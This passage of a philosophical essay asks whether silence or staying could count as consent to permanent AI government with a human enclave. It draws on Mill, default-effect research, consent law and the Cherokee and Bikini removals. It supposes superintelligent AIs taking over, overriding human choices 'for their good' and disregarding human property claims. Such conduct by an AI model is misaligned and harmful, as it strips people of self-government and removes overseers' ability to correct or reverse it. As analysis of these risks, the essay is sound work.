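An enclave that stayed open might therefore help to meet Mill's objection. A supporter who could move there at seventy, after forty years of AI rule, would not have given up her freedom for good. An offer that closed after a year would be much closer to the slave's contract. But even a permanently open enclave would protect only individuals, because humanity as a whole would still have made a choice it could never revisit.

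Mill's other argument is about what good government does to people. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagines a perfect despot, a man of "superhuman mental activity" who manages everything for a passive nation, and asks what sort of people would develop under him. He expects them to stop thinking seriously about public affairs, since their thoughts would have no effect. So someone who cares only about results could still oppose handing the world to an AI that never made a mistake, if those results include the effect on people's character.

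Bentham's Bulldog could reply that an AI wise enough to rule would see this danger too and leave people plenty to decide. That would not satisfy the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds, as Rost explains, that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. A slave with a kind and lazy master may do as he pleases all day, but only with the master's permission. The AI's subjects would likewise need its permission to make the choices it returned to them. The same would be true of people in an enclave if the AI outside could abolish it whenever it liked.

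Mill is an awkward ally for the refusers, however. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he calls despotism "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", so long as it improves them. A superintelligence might regard all of humanity as Mill regarded Indians. The best response is that Mill was wrong about India, and that his mistake shows the danger of letting rulers judge when their subjects are ready for freedom. India's rulers made that judgment, and they had every reason to keep finding that Indians weren't ready.

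### A right to go on holding power

Many opponents of successionism compare humanity to a family rather than arguing from political theory. A mother would not let anyone replace her children with kinder and cleverer ones, and she doesn't have to prove that hers are the best available. Likewise, people may want their descendants to go on living and making decisions without having to show that humans create more value than machines would. They may keep and defend their part of the universe even if somebody proved that an AI would use it better.

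If this is right, it doesn't matter that the AI makes better decisions, and people who refuse its rule need no special exemption from it. Some people who hold this view would still accept even very great changes in human nature, if the changes came slowly and each generation endorsed them.

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends something similar without relying on a preference for one's own species. It imagines a fleet of aliens, more advanced than humans and just as conscious, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. People would be right to fight back, as Native Americans were right not to want colonists to wipe them out. The essay bases this on the basic right to life, liberty and property, and its author would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't use force. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a voluntary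 handover.

Critics object that anyone can use the argument from family feeling. If people need no justification for keeping power, perhaps developers need none for building an AI that ends human power, and the AI needs none for taking the whole universe. Defenders can answer that keeping what one has is different from taking what belongs to others. But humans might lose power gradually, through sales and contracts, without anyone violating their rights.

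Other critics feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AIs of that time. Someone who came to know a wise and compassionate AI might rather leave the future to it than have children. Still others think the debate should be about what process should govern, rather than whether humans or AIs should, because people already give up power to markets and parliaments. They add that human control could be a disaster for any AIs that can suffer.

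In the family comparison, a mother may refuse to exchange her own children, but she can't forbid her neighbours to adopt. So the argument supports a right not to be replaced or ruled against one's will, which a good enough enclave might respect. It could justify forbidding a handover among willing people only if the right to hold power belonged to humanity jointly. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) suggests why someone might think so, since a people can't be collectively self-determining if those who exercise power over it have no authority to do so. But supporters of the handover would then have to keep living under human governments they didn't want, and somebody would have to speak for humanity.

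On a less demanding version of this view, a person cannot give up the right but need not use it, just as a citizen who hasn't voted in forty years still has the right to vote. Supporters of this version could accept an AI running people's affairs for centuries, as long as those people or their descendants could really take back control. They would reject an irreversible handover but allow almost any reversible one.

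### What the enclave would be for

On a strictly outcome-based view, an enclave is justified only if it does more good than other uses of the same resources. Refusers would be happier there, and an AI with billions of galaxies could spare the room. But one solar system might support an enormous number of happy digital minds, and if their happiness justifies overriding people's votes, it could also justify taking people's homes.

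Bentham's Bulldog treats leaving the solar system to humans as a compromise. He expects that humans might go on making serious moral mistakes there, but thinks good decisions everywhere else would be worth it. A compromise depends on each side having its own reasons to keep it, and the AIs might no longer have any once the handover was complete. Raz's theory gives people who refuse AI rule a firmer claim. If governing themselves is part of the life they have made their own, the AI may have no authority over them, in which case it would have a duty to leave them alone.

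For someone who thinks people can't sign away self-government, the enclave is largely a distraction. It draws attention to how well the refusers would live, when the problem is the agreement everyone else would be making, and it could make an invalid transfer look voluntary. They might still be glad of the enclave if the handover went ahead, because it could become the only place where people remembered how to govern.

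## Whether staying counts as agreement

Even if people can authorise a permanent AI government, somebody has to show that they did. Under an opt-out, the main evidence would be that most people did nothing. Under Premise 2, people who stay when they could leave have consented, so doing nothing counts as agreement. But behavioural scientists have studied default options for decades and found that people who keep the default often mean very little by it.

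### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would donate their organs after death. One group imagined moving to a state where people became donors only if they signed up, and another imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they objected. Both groups could change their status with a click. A third group had no default and had to choose. Under the opt-in rule 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent under the opt-out rule and 79 percent in the group with no default. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, finds this troubling because the form of the question seemed to matter more than what people wanted.

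The experiment gives premise 2 some support. The opt-out produced almost the same result as asking people directly, so silence was a fairly good sign of agreement. But organ donation is popular (in one poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of it), whereas most Americans tell pollsters that they want humans to stay in control of AI. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 300 want AI rule, 200 don't mind and 500 would say no if asked. If four in five of those 500 never get round to leaving, 900 people stay, including 400 who object to AI rule.

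Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In Germany, which had an opt-in rule, 12 percent of people had agreed to be donors, compared with 99.98 percent in Austria, which had an opt-out rule. The Netherlands, which had an opt-in rule and fewer than 16 million people, sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its consent rate didn't change.

Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even experts misread these figures. He quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing them as the percentages of people "willing to donate their organs". Austria's figure is only the percentage of people who haven't objected. Ariely mistakenly infers willingness from the lack of an objection, and premise 2 relies on the same inference.

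On average, the opt-out countries had about six times the consent rate of the opt-in countries, but Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out raised actual donations only from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one influence among many, and stresses investment in the services that recover organs. Families can also object, and doctors hesitate to rely on a default. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England, where hospitals recovered organs from suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered as a donor. Some of those patients' families would probably have agreed anyway, but the gap suggests that families and doctors give explicit consent more weight than silence.

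Defaults also affect what people do with their own money. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically in 1998. Unless they chose otherwise, 3 percent of their pay went into a low-risk fund. Eighty-six percent took part, compared with 49 percent of employees hired the year before, who had to sign up. About three in five of the automatically enrolled savers kept both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that hardly any earlier employees had chosen.

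A later meta-analysis by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. If half of a group would choose something under an opt-in, an effect of that size means about three quarters would end up with it under an opt-out. The effect varied widely between studies, and some defaults have no effect. When Bronchetti and colleagues (2013) arranged for part of poor Americans' tax refunds to go into savings bonds unless they objected, people saved no more than under an opt-in, apparently because they already had plans for the money.

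People with firm views about AI rule might likewise ignore the default. But many people avoid a decision because it is important and unpleasant, which is one of Johnson and Goldstein's explanations for the low number of registered organ donors. Leaving for an enclave would also take much more effort than a click.

### Inertia, advice and indifference

Whether a default undermines consent depends on why people keep to it. Suppose a woman means to fill in the opt-out form for the enclave, but her baby falls ill and she misses the deadline. She has stayed through inertia and hasn't agreed to anything. Her neighbour knows that doing nothing will count as a yes, thinks about it for an evening and decides that the form isn't worth the trouble, so she has agreed, though without enthusiasm. The organisers would see only that neither woman returned the form, and couldn't tell which of them had agreed.

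People may also treat a default as advice. Madrian and Shea found signs of this among employees hired under the old rules, who still had to choose their own investments. Those who joined the plan after automatic enrolment began were more likely to pick the standard fund. Taking advice is compatible with consent. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best has consented to the operation, provided that he is honest and thinking of her health. But if an AI company made rule by its own system the default, it would be recommending its own product. People might also assume that experts had found AI rule safe, when the company had only picked the default that would keep the most people in.

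People who truly don't mind an outcome can still consent to it. A man who lets his friends choose a restaurant because he doesn't care where they eat has agreed to their choice, and he understands what he is letting them decide. Johnson and Goldstein suspected that many people have no preference about organ donation until somebody asks for one. Having no view yet is different from not minding. When Virginia required people to state a choice about donation, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. If the same share of humanity were undecided about AI rule, an opt-out system would count nearly two billion undecided people as supporters.

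### How the law treats silence

In 1862 an English court ruled that Paul Felthouse had no right to turn his nephew's silence into a contract. Felthouse had written to his nephew that if he heard no more about the nephew's horse, he would consider it his at the price he named. The nephew didn't reply, and an auctioneer then sold the horse to somebody else by mistake. The nephew had wanted Felthouse to have the horse but had never told him so, and Felthouse lost his suit against the auctioneer.

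European data protection law is just as strict. Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, says that "[s]ilence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity should not therefore constitute consent." The leading case is about an online lottery that the German company Planet49 ran in 2013. The page had a pre-ticked box under the entry form, consenting to cookies that would track entrants' browsing for advertisers. An appeal court in Frankfurt accepted this because it thought people would realise they could untick the box. In *Case C-673/17 Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the box did not produce valid consent, because nobody could establish objectively whether a person who left it ticked had agreed. That person might not have read the text or even noticed the box.

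The judges also looked at how the law had changed. An earlier version gave internet users only a "right to refuse" cookies, which is an opt-out. In 2009, legislators replaced that right with a requirement that users have given consent.

Planet49 told entrants they could delete the cookies or withdraw their consent whenever they liked, but this didn't make the ticked box valid. So a right to leave later doesn't supply an agreement that was missing at the start. The judges added that a company must tell people how long its cookies will last and whether anyone else can use them. But the request that Teslo quotes, for an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit, contains almost no information about what people would be accepting.

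Courts sometimes accept silence as agreement. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), owners of gas rights jointly sued an oil company over interest on late payments. Letters went to about 33,000 of them; 3,400 opted out, and the court excluded another 1,500 whom the letters couldn't reach. The remaining 28,000 or so had mostly done nothing, and the US Supreme Court held that the judgment could bind them. Their claims averaged about $100, too little to be worth a separate lawsuit, and a judge was responsible for protecting their interests.

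Supporters of a handover could argue that silence should count as agreement to AI rule too, because it would probably benefit people who didn't answer. But those people would have far more than $100 at stake, and the AI might control the courts that were supposed to protect them.

The opt-out argument bases AI's authority on each person's agreement, so staying has to meet the standard for agreement. Supporters could also point out, correctly, that no government asks its residents for anything like the consent a website needs for a cookie. But most governments don't claim that their authority comes from each resident's agreement.

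### A year to say no

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. Suppose the organisers of a handover announce on 1 January that anyone who hasn't registered for the enclave by 31 December will count as having agreed to AI rule.

For Simmons, staying can count as consent only if the situation clearly calls for consent and the person knows this. He thinks most citizens have never been in such a situation, so just living in a country isn't consent to its government. The announcement would improve on that, because the organisers would be putting the question to people. But if it missed just 1 percent of humanity, the organisers would wrongly count up to 80 million people as having agreed. Others might think the change inevitable and take the announcement as news rather than a question.

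People must also have a reasonable period in which to object, and they must know when it ends. Even a year is very short for deciding who will govern for the rest of history, especially if nobody has yet seen how an AI governs. The organisers might offer less. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco expect AI systems to begin improving themselves within months. A gradual handover, with AI taking over the tax office one year and the courts a few years later, would have no clear deadline for objecting.

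Finally, objecting must be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences. Simmons imagines a chairman who invites anyone with an objection to show it by cutting off an arm at the elbow. He could not tell from the board's silence what its members thought. The question of a fair alternative is how bad the enclave could be before leaving became too harmful. But even a good enclave could be hard to reach, and having to move to another planet would make objecting very demanding.

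The organisers could make objecting easier by letting people register a refusal without moving, but some people would then refuse and stay. Suppose a man registers his refusal but stays to look after his elderly mother. He had the chance to leave, yet he plainly hasn't consented, so premise 2 is false of him. If the organisers ignore his refusal because he stayed, then registering it was never a real way to object. Simmons's conditions therefore give the organisers reason to separate refusing from leaving, and once they do, staying by itself no longer shows agreement.

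The man was living in his own house before the AI arrived. His case therefore differs from that of a diner who eats a meal while announcing that he won't pay for it, a comparison a supporter might make. The restaurant, like Puryear's host, can set terms for what it owns.

### Use as consent

Some people in the AI debate think the public has already agreed, because so many people use the products. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Vox journalist Sigal Samuel replied in 2024 that most users don't know AI's true downsides, such as the energy it consumes, and that people often use technology under pressure. She would not be on X, for example, if journalists weren't expected to be there. Even if using a chatbot is consent to that chatbot, she argued, it isn't consent to the larger project of building AGI.

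Her last point is the most convincing. People often agree to things without knowing every side effect, and a journalist who joins X for her career has still chosen to join it. But someone who asks a chatbot to plan the week's meals has said nothing about who should govern. The judges in the Planet49 case reasoned similarly. The company argued that people who pressed the button to enter the lottery had also accepted the cookies. The judges replied that consent must be specific, so a choice made for another purpose doesn't count.

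Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* notes that most people don't read the terms and conditions they supposedly accept when they use new apps, and finds almost no meaningful way to opt out of unregulated ones. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. This is a weak objection to selling an ordinary product, which companies do without a public vote, but it is much stronger against someone who counts sales of the product as votes for a new form of government.

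An opt-out also gives people only a crude choice between staying and leaving. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* describes the code that websites have long used to instruct automated visitors. A site's owner can use it to say whether a program may visit, but not what the program may do with the material it collects, and AI companies treat a failure to object as permission. Similarly, a woman who wanted an AI to run the hospitals but not the courts could only stay or leave, and the organisers would misrecord her view either way.

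Using roads and other services would be even weaker evidence of agreement after a handover to AI. If an AI ran every road, pharmacy and water company, a person could avoid giving what Locke called tacit consent only by staying indoors without food or medicine. Someone who bought pills from the AI's pharmacy might owe it money for them, but the purchase wouldn't make her its subject.

### Children and people born later

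About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so nearly a third of humanity would be too young to consent to a handover when it happened. Their parents would decide whether they moved to the enclave.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that some of a child's rights are held in trust until she grows up. She can't use them yet, but adults can already violate them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, for example, but anyone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated its right to walk there. Similarly, a child has a right to reach adulthood with important choices still open, including what religion to follow and how to live.

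Feinberg discussed *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about age 14. The court thought an extra year or two of school might be necessary for life in modern society but was much less important for life on an Amish farm. Feinberg objected that this reasoning assumed the children would lead an Amish life. He argued that a neutral court would want them to have an education that left both lives possible.

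A family that moved to Kh's distant galaxy would fail this test completely, because the daughter could never come back, whatever she thought at 18. Parents who stayed would also leave their son no choice if the enclave closed to newcomers after a year. They might also shut him out less obviously, by letting an AI alter his brain to help him learn when the enclave bans people with such alterations. This would be close to Feinberg's example of the baby's legs.

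Illness is a harder case. Suppose a nine-year-old in the enclave has a cancer that only the AI's doctors can cure, and her parents refuse their help. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court wrote that "[p]arents may be free to become martyrs themselves", but that they aren't free to make martyrs of their children. Judges in many countries order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them as Jehovah's Witnesses. Human judges in the enclave could send the girl outside for treatment. If the AI came in to fetch her, the enclave would be subject to its authority, contrary to premise 3.

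No upbringing can keep every future open. A girl who practises the violin for five hours a day, for example, won't also become an Olympic gymnast. The philosopher Claudia Mills, among others, has criticised Feinberg's ideal on these grounds. A more modest version would require only that children grow up able to live on either side of the border. Schools in the enclave would have to explain honestly what AI could offer, while schools outside would have to teach children how to manage without it, including how to govern themselves. Teaching self-government might be harder to keep up when nobody outside needed the skill.

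The Amish baptise only people who are old enough to ask for it, usually in their late teens or early twenties, because they believe a baby can't make a commitment. More than four in five of their children join, but this is weaker evidence of free choice because their schooling ends so early.

Nobody can ask unborn people whether they agree to a handover. About 130 million babies are born each year, so within a decade more than a billion people would be living under arrangements they had never had a chance to refuse. After a century, almost everyone who had made the original choice would be dead. Later generations could still refuse the arrangements even if they owed their existence to the handover. A supporter might argue that they would, since different people would have met and had children without it. But a woman whose parents had an arranged marriage also owes her existence to it, and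 she may still refuse one for herself.

### Asking first, asking again and letting people back

An opt-in would solve the problem of inertia, because nobody would be under AI rule merely for having missed a deadline. But it would also leave out some people who wanted to join. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, half of the employees who had to sign up weren't saving, and some of them surely meant to. If AI could cure most diseases, people might die because they had never returned a form. Johnson and Goldstein pointed out that every policy needs a rule for people who do nothing, so any rule will put some of them in the wrong place. A good reason to prefer the opt-in is that a person who forgets to join can join next month, whereas a person included by mistake in a permanent arrangement may never get out.

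The Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) calls for a collective opt-in, a "democratic greenlight" for AGI. Developers would have to get public approval as well as follow safety rules. This would answer the complaint that nobody asked the public, although people who voted against AGI still wouldn't have agreed to it. No opt-in would help much if people were badly informed, or if an AI could persuade almost anyone to sign.

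Asking people again, perhaps every ten years, would let them choose with more knowledge. They could judge AI rule by what it had done, and those who had grown up since the last choice would get a turn. The organisers would have to require an answer each time, because if silence renewed the arrangement, some people would stay in it only because they forgot to opt out. Even then, familiarity would favour the side each person already lived on. Letting young adults spend a year across the border before they decided might help.

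A right of return would protect people who change their minds. Regret doesn't normally cancel an agreement such as the sale of a car, but much more is at stake in agreeing to a government. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time, and requires withdrawing to be as easy as agreeing. It would be strange to give people less protection when they agreed to a government. Returning would also let someone correct the record if the organisers had wrongly counted her silence as a yes, though her silence still wouldn't count as consent for the years she had already spent there.

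To maintain the right, the enclave would need to hold land and houses in reserve for people who came later. If 400 million people moved there at the start and one in a thousand of the other 7.6 billion followed each year, another 380 million would arrive within fifty years, nearly doubling its population, not counting births. The enclave would also need to decide what to do about people whose bodies or minds the AI had changed, since they might be unable to live without the technology it was set up to exclude.

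## What happened when peoples were offered a reserve

A right of return, like the enclave itself, is worth having only if somebody keeps honouring it, perhaps for centuries. No AI has yet had to keep such a promise, but governments have, often after taking most of a territory and offering its inhabitants a smaller place of their own. The United States did this to the Cherokee in 1835 and to the people of Bikini Atoll in 1946. In 1887 it began to break up the reservations it had promised to many other peoples.

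### The Treaty of New Echota

In the early 1830s the Cherokee governed themselves on land that Georgia wanted, especially after prospectors found gold there. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the Cherokee had never given up the right to govern their land, but President Andrew Jackson's administration didn't enforce the ruling, and Georgia distributed the land to white settlers by lottery.

The federal government offered the Cherokee $5 million and new land in what is now Oklahoma. Its commissioners called a council at New Echota, Georgia, for 21 December 1835. According to the preamble of the resulting treaty, *Articles of a Treaty* (1835), they announced beforehand that anyone who stayed away would count as having given "assent and sanction" to whatever the council did. Most of the nation stayed away, and under this opt-out rule the commissioners counted them as consenting.

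Twenty Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota on 29 December, and two more signed the following March. The ethnographer James Mooney notes that no officer of the Cherokee Nation was present or represented. The Nation had sent its own delegation to Washington with full powers to negotiate, although American officials had warned that the president would not receive it. The principal chief, John Ross, wrote to Congress that the treaty was "not the act of our Nation" (National Park Service, *Chief John Ross Protests the Treaty of New Echota*).

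According to the preamble, the signers' difficulties were "daily increasing" and they saw no other way out. They may well have been right that Georgia would take the land whatever they did. But the government that wanted their signatures could have enforced the court's ruling and chose not to, so the agreement would probably not pass Klosko's test.

A petition against the treaty carried 3,352 Cherokee signatures, according to DocsTeach's *Cherokee Petition in Protest of the New Echota Treaty*. Congress set it aside, and the Senate ratified the treaty by one vote in May 1836. A further protest in February 1838, which The Liberator Files reproduces, had 15,665 names. There were only about 16,000 Cherokee to remove, so the list must have included children. White leaders questioned such signatures and said that Ross, who had mixed ancestry, didn't truly represent his people. But Ross's side won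 when the Cherokee held elections, as Inskeep points out in *The Record of Opposition*. Even if most of the names were worthless, the objectors far outnumbered the treaty's 22 signers.

Under Article 12 of the treaty, heads of families who wanted to stay in North Carolina, Tennessee and Alabama could buy 160 acres each at the lowest government price and live under state law, provided that they seemed likely to become "useful citizens". The signers had pressed for this and would probably not have signed without it. Then Jackson decided that the whole nation should leave together, and supplementary articles of 1 March 1836 cancelled the right to buy land after nine weeks.

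The government promised the Cherokee a generous refuge of 7.8 million acres, or nearly 500 for each person, along with wagons, steamboats and a doctor for every party of emigrants. All but about 2,000 still refused to go. In 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with 3,000 troops to force them out. Some walked up to 1,000 miles, and about 4,000 died on the way.

Article 5 promised the survivors that no state or territory would ever include their new land "without their consent".

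### Breaking up the reservations

That promise lasted about one lifetime. In 1887 Congress passed the Dawes Act, which divided reservations into private plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, and offered the remaining land for sale as "surplus". If 500 families on a 200,000-acre reservation each received 160 acres, the government could sell the other 120,000 acres to outsiders.

The National Library of Medicine's *1887* reports that more than 86 million acres, over 60 percent of the remaining Native land, passed to other owners by 1934. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page for American officials, reports a slightly larger loss, from 138 million acres to 48 million. The encyclopedia entry *Dawes General Allotment Act* says 52 million acres were left. By any of these figures, Native peoples lost between three fifths and two thirds of the land they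 still had.

Many supporters of the law meant well and believed that private farms would make Native families prosperous. FEMA notes that they didn't foresee the results. Swindlers took some plots, and many nomadic people couldn't adjust to farming. Inheritance divided the rest. If a man with 160 acres had four children and each of them had four more, his grandchildren would get ten acres each, probably in scattered pieces. An AI could also dismantle an enclave out of concern for the people in it, for instance because their children were dying of diseases it knew how to cure.

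Tribes resisted allotment, and the government pressured them to accept it. Refusing didn't preserve what people had, because, according to the National Archives, the allotments of individuals who did not accept the government's requirements went to non-Native buyers. The policy also weakened anyone who might have refused on behalf of the group. Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land under the Dawes Act of 1887* quotes the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who said in 1890 that the government would deal with Native people "not as nations or tribes or bands, but as individual citizens."

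The original Dawes Act left out the Cherokee, but in 1893 President Grover Cleveland appointed a commission to negotiate with them and four other nations. According to DocsTeach's *Dawes Act*, the resulting laws gave each enrolled member a share of the common land in exchange for abolishing the tribal governments. In 1903, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override treaties with Native nations, even one that required their consent before anybody took more land. Oklahoma became a state in 1907, with the Cherokee country inside it.

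Much of the land passed out of Native ownership after the government stopped holding it in trust and the owners became free to sell. An enclave that its residents could sell plot by plot would face the same danger as the galaxy tickets in *AI 2040*.

### "For the good of mankind"

On Bikini, the people concerned were present and answered, unlike at New Echota. On Sunday 10 February 1946, after church, Commodore Ben Wyatt, the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, asked the atoll's 167 inhabitants to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. *The Nuclear Nomads of Bikini Atoll* (Weisgall, 1980) quotes his question from Navy records: "Would you be willing to sacrifice your island for the welfare of all men?"

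In the Navy's account, Chief Juda replied that if the tests would benefit all mankind, his people would be pleased to go elsewhere. The islanders remember him saying, after much sorrowful discussion, "We will go believing that everything is in the hands of God," according to Charles Sturt University's *A Short History of the People of Bikini Atoll*. Their version sounds more like resignation than the support for the tests that the Navy's account suggests.

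Weisgall was the Bikinians' lawyer and so not neutral, but much of his evidence comes from the Navy. He argues that the islanders could never realistically have refused. They had watched the Americans defeat Japan and had just heard Wyatt describe what an atomic bomb could do. They also depended on the Americans, who had built them a store, a school and a dispensary. The military had chosen Bikini before Wyatt asked, and the first of about 250 ships began to arrive while the islanders were preparing to leave.

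They also didn't know what they were agreeing to. According to the Nuclear Claims Tribunal's *Memorandum of Decision and Order*, American officials told them they could come home after the first series of tests, which was due to finish in early 1947. The United States exploded 23 bombs there by 1958. One, in 1954, was about 750 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and vaporised several small islands. Wyatt could hardly have warned them, since nobody had built a hydrogen bomb in 1946. Even a completely honest AI developer would have the same difficulty telling people what they would be accepting.

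The islanders could choose among three other atolls, two of which already had inhabitants. They picked Rongerik, the only uninhabited one. It had 0.63 square miles of land compared with Bikini's 2.3, though a Navy spokesman told reporters that it was about three times as large as Bikini. Its palms also bore less fruit, and many of the fish in its lagoon were poisonous. Within two months the islanders asked to go home, and the Navy refused. By early 1948 they were starving and cutting down young palm trees to eat the hearts.

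The Navy then moved them to a camp and later to Kili, a single island of 0.36 square miles. Kili had no lagoon, and for half the year the surf was so heavy that boats could rarely land. Its soil was better than Bikini's, but the Bikinians were fishermen, and one of them called Kili "a prison."

In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson declared the main islands of Bikini safe, and some families moved back. The safety estimate was based on a person eating nine grams of coconut a day, but the true figure was probably 600 or 700. Tests showed that the families were absorbing dangerous amounts of radioactive caesium, and in August 1978 the government removed all 139 residents. Weisgall blames ignorance and negligence more than malice, but the islanders were still removed a second time because they had believed officials.

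In 2001 the tribunal, which the American and Marshallese governments had set up to settle such claims, awarded the Bikinians $563,315,500 but didn't have the money to pay them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Supreme Court* reports that they received $2.3 million, about 0.4 percent of the award, and that Congress refused to provide more. They sued, but a lower court dismissed the case. FindLaw's *People of Bikini v. US* (2009) explains that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, holding that a settlement agreement had removed the courts' power to hear their claims.

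The Marshall Islands government had settled those claims for them, whereas in 1946 the Bikinians at least had their own chief to speak for them. In 1980, before the settlement, Weisgall had reported that the Bikinians didn't trust that government to act in their interests. They had voted for the losing side, and the president's father was a chief whose claim to own their atoll they rejected.

### Free, prior and informed consent

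In 2007 the United Nations adopted a Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 10, "[n]o relocation shall take place without the free, prior and informed consent" of the peoples concerned (United Nations 2007). They must also agree on fair compensation beforehand and, where possible, have the option of return. The United States was one of four countries that voted against it, but announced its support in 2010. The declaration doesn't bind governments in the way a treaty does.

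The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) defines each of these terms. Consent is free if nobody has threatened or manipulated the people and they have chosen their own representatives, which rules out the Treaty of New Echota. It is prior if the discussion begins while the project is still an idea, so Wyatt's visit came too late. It is informed if the people have been told, in a language they understand, how large the project is, how fast it will go, what harm it could do and whether it can be reversed. Consent is also a continuing process, so a single yes at the start isn't enough.

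Article 10 differs from an opt-out in what happens when people refuse or say nothing. Suppose a company wants to dig a mine where an indigenous nation lives. Under an opt-out, the company announces the mine, builds a new village elsewhere and treats everyone who hasn't asked for a house there as a supporter. Under Article 10, the company must ask the nation before moving anyone. If the nation refuses or doesn't answer, its people stay where they are.

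Other parts of the declaration are weaker. Article 19 requires governments to consult indigenous peoples "in order to obtain" their consent to new laws, and lawyers disagree about whether that amounts to a veto. Article 30 allows military activities on indigenous land if "a relevant public interest" justifies them. An official in Wyatt's position today could perhaps rely on that to hold tests near Bikini, but Article 10 has no such exception for removing the inhabitants. Under Article 28, people who lose land without their consent should normally receive land of equal quality and size, or money or other redress. Kili would not have qualified as equal land, because it had less than a sixth of Bikini's area.

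The right belongs to a people as a whole, and the Expert Mechanism says individual members can't exercise it. This prevents a buyer from bypassing the nation's leaders and collecting signatures from whoever is willing, as the commissioners did in 1835. But it also means that if the nation agrees to the mine by 600 votes to 400, the 400 may have to accept it. That wouldn't satisfy premise 1, which requires each person's own consent.

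So supporters of a handover couldn't simply adopt this standard in place of an opt-out. It would also be hard to apply to humanity, which has no council to speak for it. If each nation held the right separately, the result would be much like the earlier example of Portugal, and people who refused in nations that accepted would still need somewhere to go.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These three cases can't show how often such promises fail, because they all involve the same government and historians write more about broken promises than kept ones. In a case that has gone better, India bans visits to North Sentinel Island, and its people, who drive strangers away, still live there largely undisturbed. But they are on their own land, and India has little use for it.

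An AI might have little use for an enclave's land. Georgia's settlers wanted Cherokee farms and gold, but an AI with billions of stars would have much less reason to want one planet. It could also give refusers far more than the US Navy gave the Bikinians, enough that nobody would have to starve on the way to the enclave.

Plentiful land elsewhere didn't protect the reservations, though. In 1887 they covered only about 7 percent of what are now the lower 48 states, and other Americans already had the rest, but individual settlers without a farm still wanted one. Likewise, a world of many AIs might have plenty of energy overall and still contain some AIs that wanted more.

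An AI might also keep its word better than a government. One president made the promises to the Cherokee and another broke them 58 years later. On Bikini, government departments argued for three years over who should pay for a proper radiation survey while people went on eating contaminated food. A single AI system wouldn't lose an election or forget what it had agreed, and on Bikini it might have checked how much coconut people ate. If its makers had given it a lasting commitment to honour the enclave, refusers could be safer than any people who ever relied on a treaty. But the refusers would have to know that its makers had succeeded, and if the terms turned out to be bad, the AI's lasting commitment to them would be a disaster.

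### Why a superintelligence would respect a border

The essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that human property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence, because property depends on somebody with enough power to enforce it. The Aztecs were rich but weaker than the Spanish, who took their gold. Several AIs might find it useful to respect one another's property, as countries find it useful to keep treaties, but humans wouldn't be parties to that arrangement. AIs could disregard human claims the way people disregard dogs' territorial markings when they build houses.

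The essay is mostly about investors who expect their shares in AI companies to buy them galaxies. An enclave is a much smaller request, but the argument applies to any border that humans can't defend.

Assadi gives the best reply in *The case for AI property rights*. He would let AIs own property, to give them a stake in the legal system. An AI that saw others robbing humans would then worry that it might be next, and would want to prevent the robbery even if humans were easy to rob. *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that, without such rights, humans and AIs would each do best by disabling the other first. Letting AIs own property and make contracts would give both sides something to gain from peaceful trade.

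A model from evolutionary biology shows what this reply needs. Two animals meet over a patch of ground worth 10 points to either, and losing a fight costs 30. If they are evenly matched, each can expect

½ × 10 − ½ × 30 = −10

from a fight, so an intruder does better to leave and get nothing. Respect for owners can therefore arise without any police. But an intruder that is certain to win gets 10 by attacking. An enclave facing a superintelligence would be in the position of the weaker animal, so its safety would depend on whether other AIs would punish the attack.

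American settlers took Native land for generations without becoming noticeably less secure in their own titles. Georgia's land lotteries even made stolen Cherokee land the legal property of the winners. The settlers didn't fear that their own land would be taken next, because they saw the Cherokee as a different kind of owner. AIs might see humans the same way, and so feel safe taking human property. But they would have one reason for caution that the settlers lacked. Each AI could expect newer and stronger ones to replace it, so it might want a rule that protected the weak.

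### A refuge that somebody can take back

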